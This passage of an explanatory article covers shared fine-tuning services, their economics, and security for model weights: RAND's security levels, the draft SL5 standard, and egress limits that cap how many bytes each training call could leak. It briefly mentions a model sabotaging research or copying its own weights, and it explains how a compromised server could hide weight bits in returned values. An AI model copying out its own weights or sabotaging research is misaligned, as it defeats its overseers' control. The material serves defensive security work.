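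Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that most interpretability research used models far behind the best open ones, and even further behind the best closed ones. Anyone was allowed to use the better open models, but researchers lacked the computing power and engineering to do so. A host can provide both without handling any secrets.

Open models also keep experiments repeatable. If Tinker drops a model, researchers can load the same weights on another host. When OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o in January 2027, researchers will no longer be able to repeat the original emergent-misalignment experiment through OpenAI's API.

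The tutoring study allows a partial test of whether an open model can stand in for a closed one. The researchers first audited Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose weights are closed, and then used Qwen3-32B for the training and the weight analysis. Before fine-tuning, the two models behaved almost identically on the 589 training cases. Gemini averaged 0.197 on the adaptivity score and Qwen 0.184, and they repeated themselves equally often. But these cases came from the kinds of lesson where Gemini had scored worst, so the match doesn't show that Qwen could replace Gemini where Gemini was strong. The researchers limit their claims about the weights to Qwen.

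Only two of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested showed emergent misalignment consistently, so a team that used one of the other ten in place of GPT-4o could easily have missed the effect.

Open models are therefore enough for developing a method or showing that something can happen. Researchers can't use them to determine whether a particular closed model has a flaw, or how its developer's safety training holds up under further training. They could answer the second question through a Tinker-style interface to the closed model, using the calls it already has. To find the cause inside the network, they would also need some of the missing calls for activations, or would have to work at the company.

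## Why do hosts share one base model among many users?

Some of the limits in the last section are economic. If researchers could change the base model itself, each would need a separate copy. LoRA leaves the base model frozen, so a host can load one copy and let many people train adapters on it at the same time. Engineers call this *multi-tenancy*, and it is the main reason a training run on a service like Tinker can cost less than $15.

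### The memory 100 users need

Suppose 100 people are each training an adapter on a dense model with 200 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 400 GB and fill five GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. A separate copy for each person would take up 40 TB in total and fill 500 GPUs.

A rank-32 adapter for a dense model of this size would have somewhat under a billion parameters. During training, the host stores four numbers for each one: the parameter, its gradient and Adam's two running averages. Rounding up to a billion parameters, at four bytes per number, gives 16 GB per user.

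| | 100 separate copies | One shared copy |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 40 TB | 0.4 TB |
| Adapters, gradients and optimizer averages | 1.6 TB | 1.6 TB |
| Total | 41.6 TB | 2 TB |

Sharing saves about 95% of the memory, not counting activations, which depend on how much text is in the batch. Most of the remaining memory holds the users' own training state, so the host can save more by moving that state off the GPUs whenever a user is idle. Adapters for mixture-of-experts models can be larger, because each expert may get its own. Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026), which describes a training service with the same calls as Tinker, reports a rank-16 adapter of 1.7 GB for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is 2.8% of the size of the full model file.

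Sharing also saves time. To generate one token with the 200-billion-parameter model, the GPUs must read all 400 GB of weights from their memory. Eight H100 GPUs can together read about 27 TB per second, so this takes around 15 milliseconds, whether they are producing a token for one user or for each of 64 users. Sharing also helps when training with small batches. In *ALTO*, Zuo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that small batches gave the best adapters but left much of a GPU idle. By combining many users' small batches, a host can keep its GPUs busy without making anyone train on a large one.

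### How different adapters share a batch

An adapted layer computes Wx + BAx (leaving out the scaling factor). All users share W, so the host can stack their inputs and multiply them by W in one operation. It then computes the small BAx term separately for each user and adds it to that user's row.

In the one-weight model, W is −0.5. Suppose one customer's adapter adds 0.3 to it and another's subtracts 0.2:

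| | Input | Shared part | Adapter's part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | 2 | −0.5 × 2 = −1.0 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Customer 2 | 3 | −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 | −0.2 × 3 = −0.6 | −2.1 |

If the host merged each adapter into its own copy of the base weights, it would have two models with weights of −0.2 and −0.7, and could no longer compute the shared part once for both.

A GPU wastes time if it has to start a separate program for each adapter's small multiplications. Two research systems from 2023 addressed this for text generation. Punica introduced a GPU program that handles all the adapters in a batch together. S-LoRA managed GPU memory in small pages so that one server could offer thousands of adapters. Zuo and colleagues point out that neither system's GPU programs can run a backward pass, so they can't be used for training.

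In MinT, Mind Lab applied the same idea to a catalog of one million adapters for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested samples of it on a server with four GPUs. The server kept up to 550 adapters in its ordinary memory and used as many as 64 different ones in a single batch. The rest stayed in storage until someone requested them. With 64 adapters already loaded, every request got its first token within five seconds when requests arrived at two per second, but only 72% did at four per second.

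Generation is somewhat slower with a separate adapter than with one merged into the base model. In Mind Lab's tests, a 4-billion-parameter model generated 15.6 tokens per second with a separate adapter and 20.6 with a merged one. But the merged model was an 8 GB file that took 72 seconds to create and load, while the adapter was about 0.26 GB and loaded in a fraction of a second. Reinforcement learning updates the sampler repeatedly, so faster loading matters more there.

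### Training in clock cycles

When a script creates a training client, Tinker assigns the run to a *worker pool*, a group of machines that train several users' adapters in lockstep. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* calls each round of work a *clock cycle*, during which the pool can run a forward-backward pass and an optimizer step for every adapter with work waiting.

A script that misses the start of a cycle has to wait for the next one. The simplest way to write a training step is to request the forward-backward pass, wait for the result, and then request the optimizer step. This takes three cycles:

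| Cycle | Waiting after each call | Submitting both calls together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward-backward pass | Forward-backward pass and optimizer step |
| 2 | Nothing, because the result reached the client after this cycle began | Free for the next batch |
| 3 | Optimizer step | Free for another batch |

The short Tinker loop shown earlier submits both calls together, but it waits for their results before sending the next batch. It therefore misses every other cycle and typically uses two per step. To use only one, the script has to send the next batch before collecting the previous results, which programmers call *pipelining*:

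```python
def submit(step):
    return [
        trainer.forward_backward(batches[step], "cross_entropy"),
        trainer.optim_step(AdamParams(learning_rate=schedule(step))),
    ]

waiting = submit(0)
for step in range(1, len(batches)):
    upcoming = submit(step)
    for future in waiting:
        future.result()
    waiting = upcoming
for future in waiting:
    future.result()
```

Tinker runs each client's requests in order, so the second batch still trains the weights that the first batch updated. If a cycle lasted 10 seconds, the 1,500 steps of the insecure-code experiment would take 12.5 hours at three cycles per step, 8.3 hours at two and 4.2 hours at one. The price would be the same in all three cases because Tinker charges by the token.

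Some methods can't use every cycle. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the next batch doesn't exist until the updated model has generated it. With a custom loss that runs on the client, the derivatives may arrive just after the second cycle has begun, so the second pass has to wait for the third. This probably explains why such losses can take up to three times as long.

Small batches don't speed up a step, because the cycle takes the same time for everyone in the pool. Thinking Machines accepts this delay to keep the machines busy.

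### What MinT and ALTO gain from sharing

MinT lets users take turns instead of combining their training batches. Each trainer keeps the base model loaded and works on one adapter at a time. To switch users, it saves the current adapter, its accumulated gradients and its optimizer averages, then loads the next user's. Mind Lab chose this design because a single reinforcement-learning batch usually has enough tokens to keep the GPUs busy. The GPUs sit idle between batches, while the trainer waits for rollouts or an evaluation.

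ALTO, from a team mostly at Rice University, does combine batches. It is for researchers who train many adapters with different learning rates, ranks and batch sizes and keep the best. When the base model is too big for one GPU, ALTO splits it among several and gives each GPU its own set of adapters, so the GPUs don't need to exchange adapter gradients. It also stops weak runs early, keeping only the best quarter of the adapters after the first 5% of the steps and later dropping any whose loss starts rising or that begin to memorize the data.

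| System and test | Compared with | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| MinT, three reinforcement-learning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model | The same runs one after another | 1.77× |
| MinT, three runs on a 30-billion-parameter model | The same runs one after another | 1.45× |
| ALTO's batching alone, 32 adapters on a 1-billion-parameter model | Training one adapter at a time | 2.5× to 5.1× |
| ALTO with all its features, 60 or 64 adapters on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters | LoRAFusion, an earlier batching system | Up to 13.8× |

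MinT's comparison is the easiest to interpret because both schedules used the same base-model allocation and peak memory. On the smaller model, the three runs took 29 minutes instead of 51. A service with hundreds of users could fill the gaps in its schedule more completely, but these tests don't measure that.

ALTO's headline speedup is a less useful measure of the gains from sharing, because most of it comes from stopping weak runs, which saved 72% to 83% of the training examples. The paper is also inconsistent about the baseline, naming LoRAFusion in its results but sequential training or another method in its description of the measurements. In a test with preference tuning, the full system was 4.7 times as fast as training adapters one by one and 2.7 times as fast as batching alone. Batching by itself therefore made training about 1.7 times as fast.

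A host can't decide for its customers which runs are weak, but Tinker users can judge for themselves because they see the loss during training. If a researcher tries 40 settings and continues only the best 10 after the first 5% of the steps, the total compute is 40 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.95 = 11.5 full runs instead of 40. This could discard the best setting if it starts slowly, but in tests by Zuo and colleagues, the setting that finished best was always in the top quarter after 5% of the steps.

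### What a run costs

Tinker charges separately for reading prompts, generating text and training. These were Thinking Machines Lab's prices per million tokens in November 2026 for a small model and for the largest on its list:

| | Qwen3-8B | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in total | 8 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 8 billion | 104 billion |
| Reading a prompt | $0.195 | $6.00 |
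| Generating text | $0.60 | $25.00 |
| Training | $0.44 | $32.00 |

A supervised run that makes three passes through 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each trains on 30 million tokens. This costs $13.20 with Qwen3-8B and $960 with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A reinforcement-learning run incurs all three charges. With 100 steps, 128 rollouts per step, 200-token prompts and 1,000-token responses, the model reads 2.56 million tokens, generates 12.8 million and trains on 15.36 million. This costs $0.50 + $7.68 + $6.76 = $14.94 for Qwen3-8B and about $827 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Discounts for repeated prompts would lower both figures slightly.

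For mixture-of-experts models, Thinking Machines Lab bases the price on the number of parameters each token uses. Training Inkling 2 Small, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, costs $1.50 per million tokens, while training the dense Qwen3.8-27B costs $4.10. This pricing is possible because many users share the model. A customer running Inkling 2 Small alone would have to pay for enough GPUs to hold all 594 billion parameters, even though each token uses only a small fraction of them.

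A forward pass alone costs as much as a full training pass when a training client requests it. A custom loss that runs on the client could therefore double the training bill, even though it needs only 1.5 times the computation.

A whole fine-tuning project costs much more than its final training run. In a demonstration reported in 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B by itself. It wrote the evaluation, prepared the data, compared several ways of training and corrected its mistakes. This took 4 hours 17 minutes and cost $426, while one supervised run of 30 million tokens on the same model would cost about $22 at Tinker's rate.

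### When is renting GPUs cheaper?

For a small model, renting becomes cheaper at a fairly low level of use. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that an A100 GPU can train an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model on 14 million tokens per hour. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out these GPUs at $1.30 per hour. If the GPU is always busy, training costs:

$1.30 / 14 million tokens ≈ $0.093 per million tokens

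Tinker charges $0.44, so renting a GPU breaks even when it is training for 0.093 / 0.44 ≈ 21% of the hours the researcher pays for. Renting is cheaper for anyone who trains on more than about 3 million tokens per paid hour.

Huynh puts the crossover higher, at 40% to 50%, but this doesn't follow from the article's own figures. That range would be about right if the GPU processed only 6 or 7 million tokens per hour, which is plausible for less optimized software. Researchers should therefore measure their own processing speed before deciding.

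The 30-million-token run would cost $2.79 on a fully used rented GPU, saving about $10. That wouldn't pay for an hour of a researcher's time setting up the machine. A team that trains on 3 billion tokens every month would save about $1,040 a month, which could justify the work.

With a large model, however, a researcher has to rent enough GPUs to hold the whole model. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro alone would fill 70 GPUs with 80 GB each. Even at $1.30 per GPU-hour, these would cost $91 an hour, including while the researcher fixes bugs. To match Tinker's price, the cluster would have to train on 2.8 million tokens per paid hour. That rate is slow for 70 GPUs, but someone has to make them work together and recover when one fails. Huynh recommends Tinker for large models like this, even though doing so goes against Beam's commercial interest.

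Fireworks AI sells both shared and dedicated GPUs. Its *Own your intelligence* recommends shared GPUs for quick experiments and dedicated ones, billed by the hour, for sustained heavy use. It doesn't say at what level of use to switch.

### What sharing rules out

The base model has to stay frozen because if one of the 100 users changed W, the other 99 users' models would behave differently in the middle of an experiment. A user who wants to train all the weights therefore needs a private copy. Fireworks AI's *Serverless Training*, for example, allows only LoRA on its shared GPUs and sends customers who want full-weight training to dedicated ones.

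The list of models has to be short because each model needs its own GPUs. One hundred users of one 200-billion-parameter model can share 400 GB of weights, but if they choose 20 different models of that size, the host has to load 8 TB. Thinking Machines Lab shifts GPUs between models as demand changes, but a model with very few users still takes up memory that a popular one could use. On June 12, 2026, the company retired 19 models, including its six remaining Llama models.

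The operations also have to be uniform, since all the users' data in a batch goes through the same layers together. MinT still allows some variation. It accepts adapters of different ranks by padding the smaller ones with unused rows, and it lets users choose which layers to adapt, within limits set when the server starts.

The host can easily support new losses, because applying a different formula to each user's rows takes almost no extra computation. Training an adapter on one token with the 200-billion-parameter model takes about 800 billion arithmetic operations. Once the host has the logprobs, a typical loss adds only a few more per token. A mistake in one user's formula needn't affect anyone else's training.

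If one user added a new kind of attention layer, it would change the computation in the middle of the network, so that user's rows would have to leave the shared batch at every changed layer or run on a separate copy of the model. The host would also need to change both its trainer and its sampler, work out how to split the new layer among GPUs, and check that the trainer and sampler still produce matching probabilities. Even a published design can take this much work. For MinT to support the sparse attention in the GLM-5 models, Mind Lab had to patch its training software, write new code for loading adapters into the sampler, and correct for differences between the trainer and sampler. A host can justify that work for a model that many customers want, but rarely for one researcher's idea.

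By this reasoning, steering should add relatively little computation. Adding a vector to one user's activations at one layer doesn't change the shared multiplications and takes less work than applying an adapter. Probes are similar. The economics of sharing therefore don't explain why Tinker lacks calls for steering and probes.

### What do the tenants share?

Users of a shared service use the same base weights, GPUs and queue, but their adapters, gradients, optimizer averages and data are supposed to stay separate.

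Thinking Machines' *Data Model & Permissions* says that organizations on Tinker are completely isolated from one another. Within an organization, only the person who started a session can train, sample or save weights through it, even if colleagues can read the results. Tinker returns the same error for a project the user can't access as for one that doesn't exist, so users can't discover other people's projects from the error. Customers own their content, and Thinking Machines Lab promises never to train on it.

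These rules control who can request what, but they don't describe how Tinker separates customers whose data is on the same GPU at the same time. That separation depends on the software matching every row of a batch to the right adapter and returning the result to the right client. A bug in that step could give one customer another's output without breaking any access rule.

Hosts promise much less about speed. Thinking Machines Lab says delays on Tinker depend on how busy the system is. It also asks users not to cancel and resend slow requests, because the extra work slows the service for everyone. Fireworks AI limits how many requests each account can send to its shared GPUs. It sets no such limits for customers with dedicated GPUs, who don't compete with other users for capacity.

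Mind Lab measured how much one group of users can slow down another. Its server was handling steady traffic for 32 loaded adapters, and 95% of requests got their first token within 0.55 seconds. When the team added 16 new adapters and immediately used them, that figure rose to 20.8 seconds for the existing users. In a second test, with 32 new adapters, loading them in the background before anyone could use them cut the figure from 24 seconds to 9.6, but the new adapters took almost seven minutes to become available.

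Sharing also makes it easier for a host to keep its weights secret. If the host ran a separate copy of the model for each of 100 researchers, it would have to protect 100 sets of weights, spread over at least 500 GPUs. With a shared model, it could serve them all from one copy, or a few if demand were high, and would have far fewer machines to guard.

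## Why do security recommendations ask for narrow access to weights?

When researchers share one copy of a model, its host has fewer machines to guard, but an employee can still copy the weights. If researchers' accounts can open the weight file, an attacker needs only one of those accounts to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organization RAND, argues that people use weights constantly but that most uses don't require unrestricted read access. It proposes that developers replace direct access with *copy-resistant interfaces*, software that runs the model for users without giving them the file.

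Security recommendations ask for narrow access to weights partly because a thief can use them almost at once. Reproducing a leading model requires the computing power, data and algorithms that went into it, but someone who steals the weights needs only hardware to run them and the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. Weights are also easier to protect than other secrets. A terabyte of weights is too large to memorize, unlike the architecture, which many engineers need to know. Researchers can also train a model or sample from it without looking at the weights.

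RAND doesn't count how many uses of weights need direct access. Redwood Research later estimated that most research at AI companies could do without detailed access to the most capable models. That estimate also supports narrow access, but like RAND's view, it is a judgment.

RAND's recommendations come mainly from interviews with 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and the others included government security officials and specialists in insider threats. RAND drew on the interviews and a literature review to list 38 ways to steal weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts estimated how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each method. RAND then generally placed each defense at the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who could plausibly use the method it blocks.

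### What each security level permits

The five levels are cumulative, so a laboratory at SL4 also has to meet the rules of SL1 to SL3. The budgets are RAND's rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rule on interfaces to the weights | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs with $1,000 | None | Open the weights, if their group has permission |
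| SL2 | A skilled professional with $10,000 | None, but weights must stay on servers | Copy weights between the company's servers |
| SL3 | Criminal groups with $1 million, and insiders | Every copy must sit behind certified calls, an output limit or an isolated network | Train and sample through the calls, or run their own code under one of the other two restrictions |
| SL4 | Most state operations, with $10 million | All outside connections must go through simple, specialized hardware | Request inference and, if necessary, training from outside |
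| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states, with $1 billion | The isolated network may have outside connections only for critical production uses | Work on the weights in person |

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. SL3 is therefore the best-supported of the levels that restrict how researchers use the weights.

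RAND's first option at SL3 is a set of calls that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. RAND suggests two calls for fine-tuning. One accepts *embedding vectors*, the lists of numbers that represent input tokens inside the model, and returns the final layer's outputs. The other accepts gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the inputs. Between the two calls, the researcher can calculate any loss, much as with Tinker's custom losses. RAND's description leaves out the optimizer step, which a host would have to add.

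Tinker's version is safer in one respect, because its clients send tokens instead of vectors they choose. In the one-weight model, a client who could set x to 2 and read the score of −1 could find the weight, −0.5, by dividing. The weights of a real network are far harder to recover, but the example shows why the security team has to examine each call.

RAND warns that a call that reads one weight by its position is unsafe, because a client can repeat it until they have every weight. It also warns that an engineer could easily extract weights through a call that runs the model with an arbitrary loss function and returns the loss. RAND doesn't explain how, but a loss function with access to the model could return the value of a chosen weight. This wouldn't work with Tinker's custom losses, which have no access to the model.

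The second option lets researchers run any code on the server that holds the weights but limits how much data can leave, for example to less than 1% of the model's size per year. This would suit interpretability work, since a researcher could study billions of activations on the server and take away a short table of results. RAND's sample figures need correcting, because fifty accounts with an allowance of 1 GB a month each could together remove 600 GB a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. The host therefore has to cap the total as well as the amount per account.

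The third option is an isolated network, where engineers can run any code and look at anything. The computers have no outside connections, and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out of the room. This gives researchers the most flexibility, but it costs more and is harder to extend to many people.

SL3 also allows at most 100 people to run code with limited output, 50 to access the isolated network and 20 to make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve every full copy. No third-party service may have access to the weights, so a laboratory couldn't put its secret model on Tinker and still meet SL3.

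At SL4, outside connections go through hardware that can't run arbitrary code and supports only a simple set of requests. These can include training, so a small set of primitives could qualify. For SL5, RAND suggests either an isolated network or a new kind of tamperproof device that holds the model weights and can only run and fine-tune the model. The device would have to restrict the loss function. On a Tinker-style interface, that means restricting the token weights too, since clients can use them to build custom losses. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and considered SL5 out of reach.

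### The standard for Security Level 5

The Security Level 5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make RAND's highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds requirements to a catalog of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips.

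The draft describes two nested networks. The outer one has no connection to the internet and can link several sites. It contains *Weight Enclaves*, each in a single building, which hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work on those models take place in an enclave.

The main safeguard against theft is control SC-7(10), which requires a physical limit on the data leaving an enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it should hold even if nobody notices the attack. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the outputs people need, and they call for other controls where it isn't. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's reasoning from its responses or combining results before sending them out. The draft gives no figure for the limit and lists it as an open question.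 Some of RAND's experts had thought such limits would prevent theft at little cost, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work.

Another control, CM-7(5), bans interactive coding inside the enclaves. All code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it can run there. This is stricter than RAND's isolated network, where engineers can experiment freely.

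Training primitives would be especially useful under this rule. The laboratory could test and sign the code behind `forward_backward` and `optim_step` once. Researchers in the outer network could then write new training loops without putting new code in the enclave. Outsiders couldn't connect over the internet, so they would have to work at an approved site.

But the freedom to combine calls also creates a risk. Thiergart and colleagues warn of *composition attacks*, in which someone arranges individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. They discuss the small programs that run on AI chips, and one defense they propose is to allow only approved sequences. A similar rule for training calls would make the calls much less useful to researchers, who use primitives because they can put them in a new order.

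The client may also be an AI model. The draft expects protected models to write and run their own research experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves. It treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy its own weights as a kind of insider threat, but leaves defenses specific to that threat for later versions.

### Do laboratories already work this way?

Thinking Machines Lab says it launched Tinker to give everyone "the same post-training API frontier labs use internally". This is plausible, since any large lab has reason to spare its researchers the work of managing GPUs. But the company doesn't name any labs, and employees at labs that use such an API may still have access to the weight files.

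Public information suggests that such interfaces exist alongside deeper access. In 2024, RAND wrote that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability, gave users full access to the weights and so met none of its three SL3 options. OpenAI's researchers needed more access than Tinker's calls provide to find GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature, though they may have used a tool that hid the weights.

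An internal training interface can make research more convenient, but it makes the weights more secure only if the laboratory also removes most employees' permission to open the checkpoint files.

Laboratories have helped to develop the stricter rules. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement, so the acknowledgment isn't evidence that either company follows the draft. Anthropic has also published design principles for *confidential inference*, which uses protected hardware to hide users' data, the model or both while the model runs. Those principles apply to serving a finished model, and training and research need their own protections.

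### How much would research slow down?

Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those likely to hurt productivity and collaboration. Some said the weights couldn't be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others called that limit unnecessary or impractical. RAND argues that narrow interfaces reduce the tradeoff between security and productivity, because they let many people train a model without being able to copy it.

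This argument is convincing for experiments that can already be run with training primitives, but less so for interpretability. A researcher exploring activations may rewrite an analysis ten times in an afternoon. If testing and signing each version took a day, the same work would take ten days. Developing the analysis on a less sensitive model first would avoid some of the delay, but the researcher would lose the chance to follow up on surprising results that appear only in the protected model.

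### Would attackers turn to the host's software?

Security recommendations would probably also apply to the software that runs the training service, because it can read every weight, whereas a researcher's account can only make API calls. RAND therefore wants the code that touches the weights to be small and to use as little outside software as possible. In its recommendations for Security Level 4 (SL4), RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they depend on so many other packages. A service that trains many users' adapters at once, with several loss functions and a fast sampler, is also complicated. A laboratory with secret weights might have to give up some of those features so that its security team can fully check the software.

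RAND also calls for independent layers of defense (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), each of which should work even if all the others fail. A hardware limit on output is particularly valuable because it would still restrict an attacker who took over the training software.

Exceptions to these restrictions could undo their protection. If a team gets a temporary copy of the weights to debug a failed training run and forgets to delete it, a thief can bypass the interface and take that copy. RAND's SL3 rule applies to every copy because exploiting less secure copies is among its 38 methods of attack. The isolated network gives people who need full access an approved place to work, so they have less reason to ask for an exception. At SL5, staff may not break the isolation even to repair a failed production system.

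It is hard to know whether a company would keep to rules limiting access to weights when a deadline was close. RAND proposes giving the security team "unreasonable" power to refuse requests from developers and executives. Without something like that, exceptions to the rules seem more likely to cause a failure than a sophisticated attack on the interface.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Narrow access to weights does little to protect the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these ideas, which include new architectures, training methods and ways of preparing data. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A competitor who steals the best ideas could save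 years of work.

Such ideas exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal them, including six absent from the framework for weights. The additions include drawing an employee into conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human contact of this kind, including employees accidentally revealing too much at a conference.

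An output limit doesn't protect training methods, because a 500-word description of one takes up about 3 kilobytes and could leave in under 30 seconds at RAND's sample limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead recommend dividing research into compartments, so that no one employee knows everything. At their highest level, people working on the most sensitive ideas couldn't work remotely or belong to more than one top compartment, and some might live on site. These restrictions would disrupt research much more than a training interface would, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects.

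The leakage of ideas is still a weak argument against protecting weights. A thief can run a stolen model immediately, but needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a laboratory might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas only at level 2. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

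## How much data could leave through each call?

The draft SL5 standard requires a physical cap on the data leaving the networks that hold the weights, but it doesn't specify how low the cap should be. To choose an *egress limit*, the maximum amount of data that may leave a protected network in a given time, the host of a training interface has to know how much data each call returns.

The safest way to count how much data could leave through a call is to assume that an attacker controls the machine holding the weights and can replace anything it returns with pieces of the model. A returned loss of 1.53, for example, could actually be 32 bits of a weight matrix. The amount that could leave therefore depends only on the size of the response. The compute needed for training doesn't protect the weights, because a compromised machine can skip the training and just send data. What an uncompromised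 machine's responses reveal is a separate question.

### Large weights and small outputs

Ryan Greenblatt argued for egress limits in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Emails and source code are small enough to leave unnoticed among ordinary traffic, but a leading model's weights can take up terabytes, and its users mostly need text. If the host lets out less data over the model's lifetime than the weights contain, even someone with full control of the servers can't copy the whole model over the network.

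Greenblatt's main uncertainty is how many tokens a model generates for each of its parameters. He expected a company's best model to generate roughly as many tokens as it has parameters. A common rule for efficient training is about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, and a company that expected to run its model on vastly more tokens than that would probably do better to spend more on training. Also, many of the tokens a model processes are prompts, which don't have to leave the data center.

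He imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights that wrote a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. If the host could compress the books to 0.1 bits per token, they would take up 10 TB, a tenth the size of the weights, but at 1 bit per token they would take up 100 TB, as much as the weights. In a small experiment for the same post, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures.

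Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force attackers to break into the building to get the weights, and a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defense. He had spent 30 to 50 hours on the idea and isn't a security expert.

Popular chatbots have since made the ratio of model size to daily output look worse. In the blog post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Roy Rinberg of Harvard estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about 1 TB. A limit that allowed that much traffic would also allow someone to copy out the whole model in a day. One commenter put both figures at 1 to 10 TB, counting the text from a single data center.

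A research interface should have a better ratio because it has far fewer users and much of its data is inbound. In supervised training, the researcher sends in millions of tokens and may need only the loss in return.

### The size of each response

Consider an imaginary model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each:

1 trillion × 4 bits = 4 trillion bits = 500 GB

A researcher might work with batches of 512 sequences of 4,000 tokens, or 2,048,000 tokens per batch. With a vocabulary of 200,000, identifying one token takes log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits, so a batch of sampled text can carry at most about 4.5 MB. Returning a 32-bit logprob for every token can add as much as 8.2 MB. At that rate, the logprobs from about 61,000 batches would equal the model in size.

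The other rows below assume that the network's hidden states are 10,000 numbers wide, at two bytes per number, and that an adapter has 2.5 billion parameters.

| What the call returns | Size | Calls that equal the model |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs for the whole vocabulary at every position | 1.6 TB | Less than one |
| One layer's hidden state at every position | 41 GB | 13 |
| Adapter with the optimizer's averages, at four bytes per number | 30 GB | 17 |
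| Adapter gradients, at four bytes per number | 10 GB | 50 |
| Adapter alone, at two bytes per number | 5 GB | 100 |
| 20 logprobs per position | 164 MB | 3,050 |
| One pooled hidden state per sequence | 10 MB | 49,000 |
| One logprob per position | 8.2 MB | 61,000 |
| Sampled tokens | 4.5 MB | 111,000 |
| Error message of 1,000 characters | 1 KB | 500 million |
| The loss and 19 other metrics | 80 bytes | 6 billion |

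Mind Lab's adapter for a mixture-of-experts model is 1.7 GB. Scaled up by parameter count, it would be about 57 GB for the model considered here, and nine downloads would equal the size of that model's weights.

Tinker's documentation is ambiguous about whether `forward_backward` returns gradients. A host must settle this because, as the gradient row shows, 50 training steps would return as much data as the model contains if gradients were included.

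Metrics and error messages hardly matter as long as the host fixes their length. An error message with no maximum length could be as large as the model. The host also has to count the bytes it sends, not just the numbers in them. Many web services send numbers as text, so "-1.3132616875" takes 13 bytes instead of four.

A reinforcement-learning step returns the sampled tokens and two sets of logprobs, one from the sampler and one from the trainer:

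4.5 + 8.2 + 8.2 ≈ 20.9 MB

A 100-step run returns about 2.1 GB this way, and downloading the finished adapter adds 5 GB, which is most of the total. If the host doesn't allow downloads, logprobs make up almost four fifths of the remaining 2.1 GB.

### Returning less

If 100 researchers each did five 100-step runs a month, they would run 600,000 steps a year. The tokens and logprobs from those steps would total 12.5 TB, 25 times the size of the model. Downloading one adapter per run would add 30 TB.

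The host can avoid those 30 TB by keeping checkpoints inside, though researchers then couldn't study the weights they had trained.

The host can avoid sending most of the logprobs by computing losses itself. For a built-in supervised loss, it could return 80 bytes of metrics instead of 8.2 MB. In reinforcement learning, the host could store the sampler's logprobs and let the client refer to them by ID, as Tinker already does with some of its sampling records. Only the tokens would have to leave, which would cut the year's total to 2.7 TB. Researchers could no longer see which tokens the model predicts badly, or measure the mismatch between sampler and trainer themselves. The host could send them the average mismatch, but they couldn't easily investigate an odd result.

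When researchers need logprobs, the host can send them with fewer bits. Eight bits can represent 256 values, which are 0.078 apart if spread evenly from 0 to −20. Rounding to the nearest value changes a logprob by at most 0.04 and an importance ratio by about 4%. Using eight bits per logprob shrinks a batch of logprobs from 8.2 MB to 2 MB. The error is probably tolerable in many training runs, but it is too large for checking whether the sampler and trainer agree to within 0.01.

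Rounding helps against a compromised machine only if the message gets shorter. If the machine rounds −1.3133 to −1.3 but still sends 32 bits, an attacker can use the spare bits to send other data. A separate device at the edge of the network has to accept eight bits per logprob and reject anything longer.

Greenblatt also suggests giving researchers a server next to the data center, with a limit on what leaves that server too. A researcher's training script could run there, receive all the logprobs it needs and send out only a summary. Researchers would keep most of the freedom of a Tinker-style loop, but the host would have to run outsiders' programs inside its protected network, on a separate machine from the weights.

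### Compressing the text

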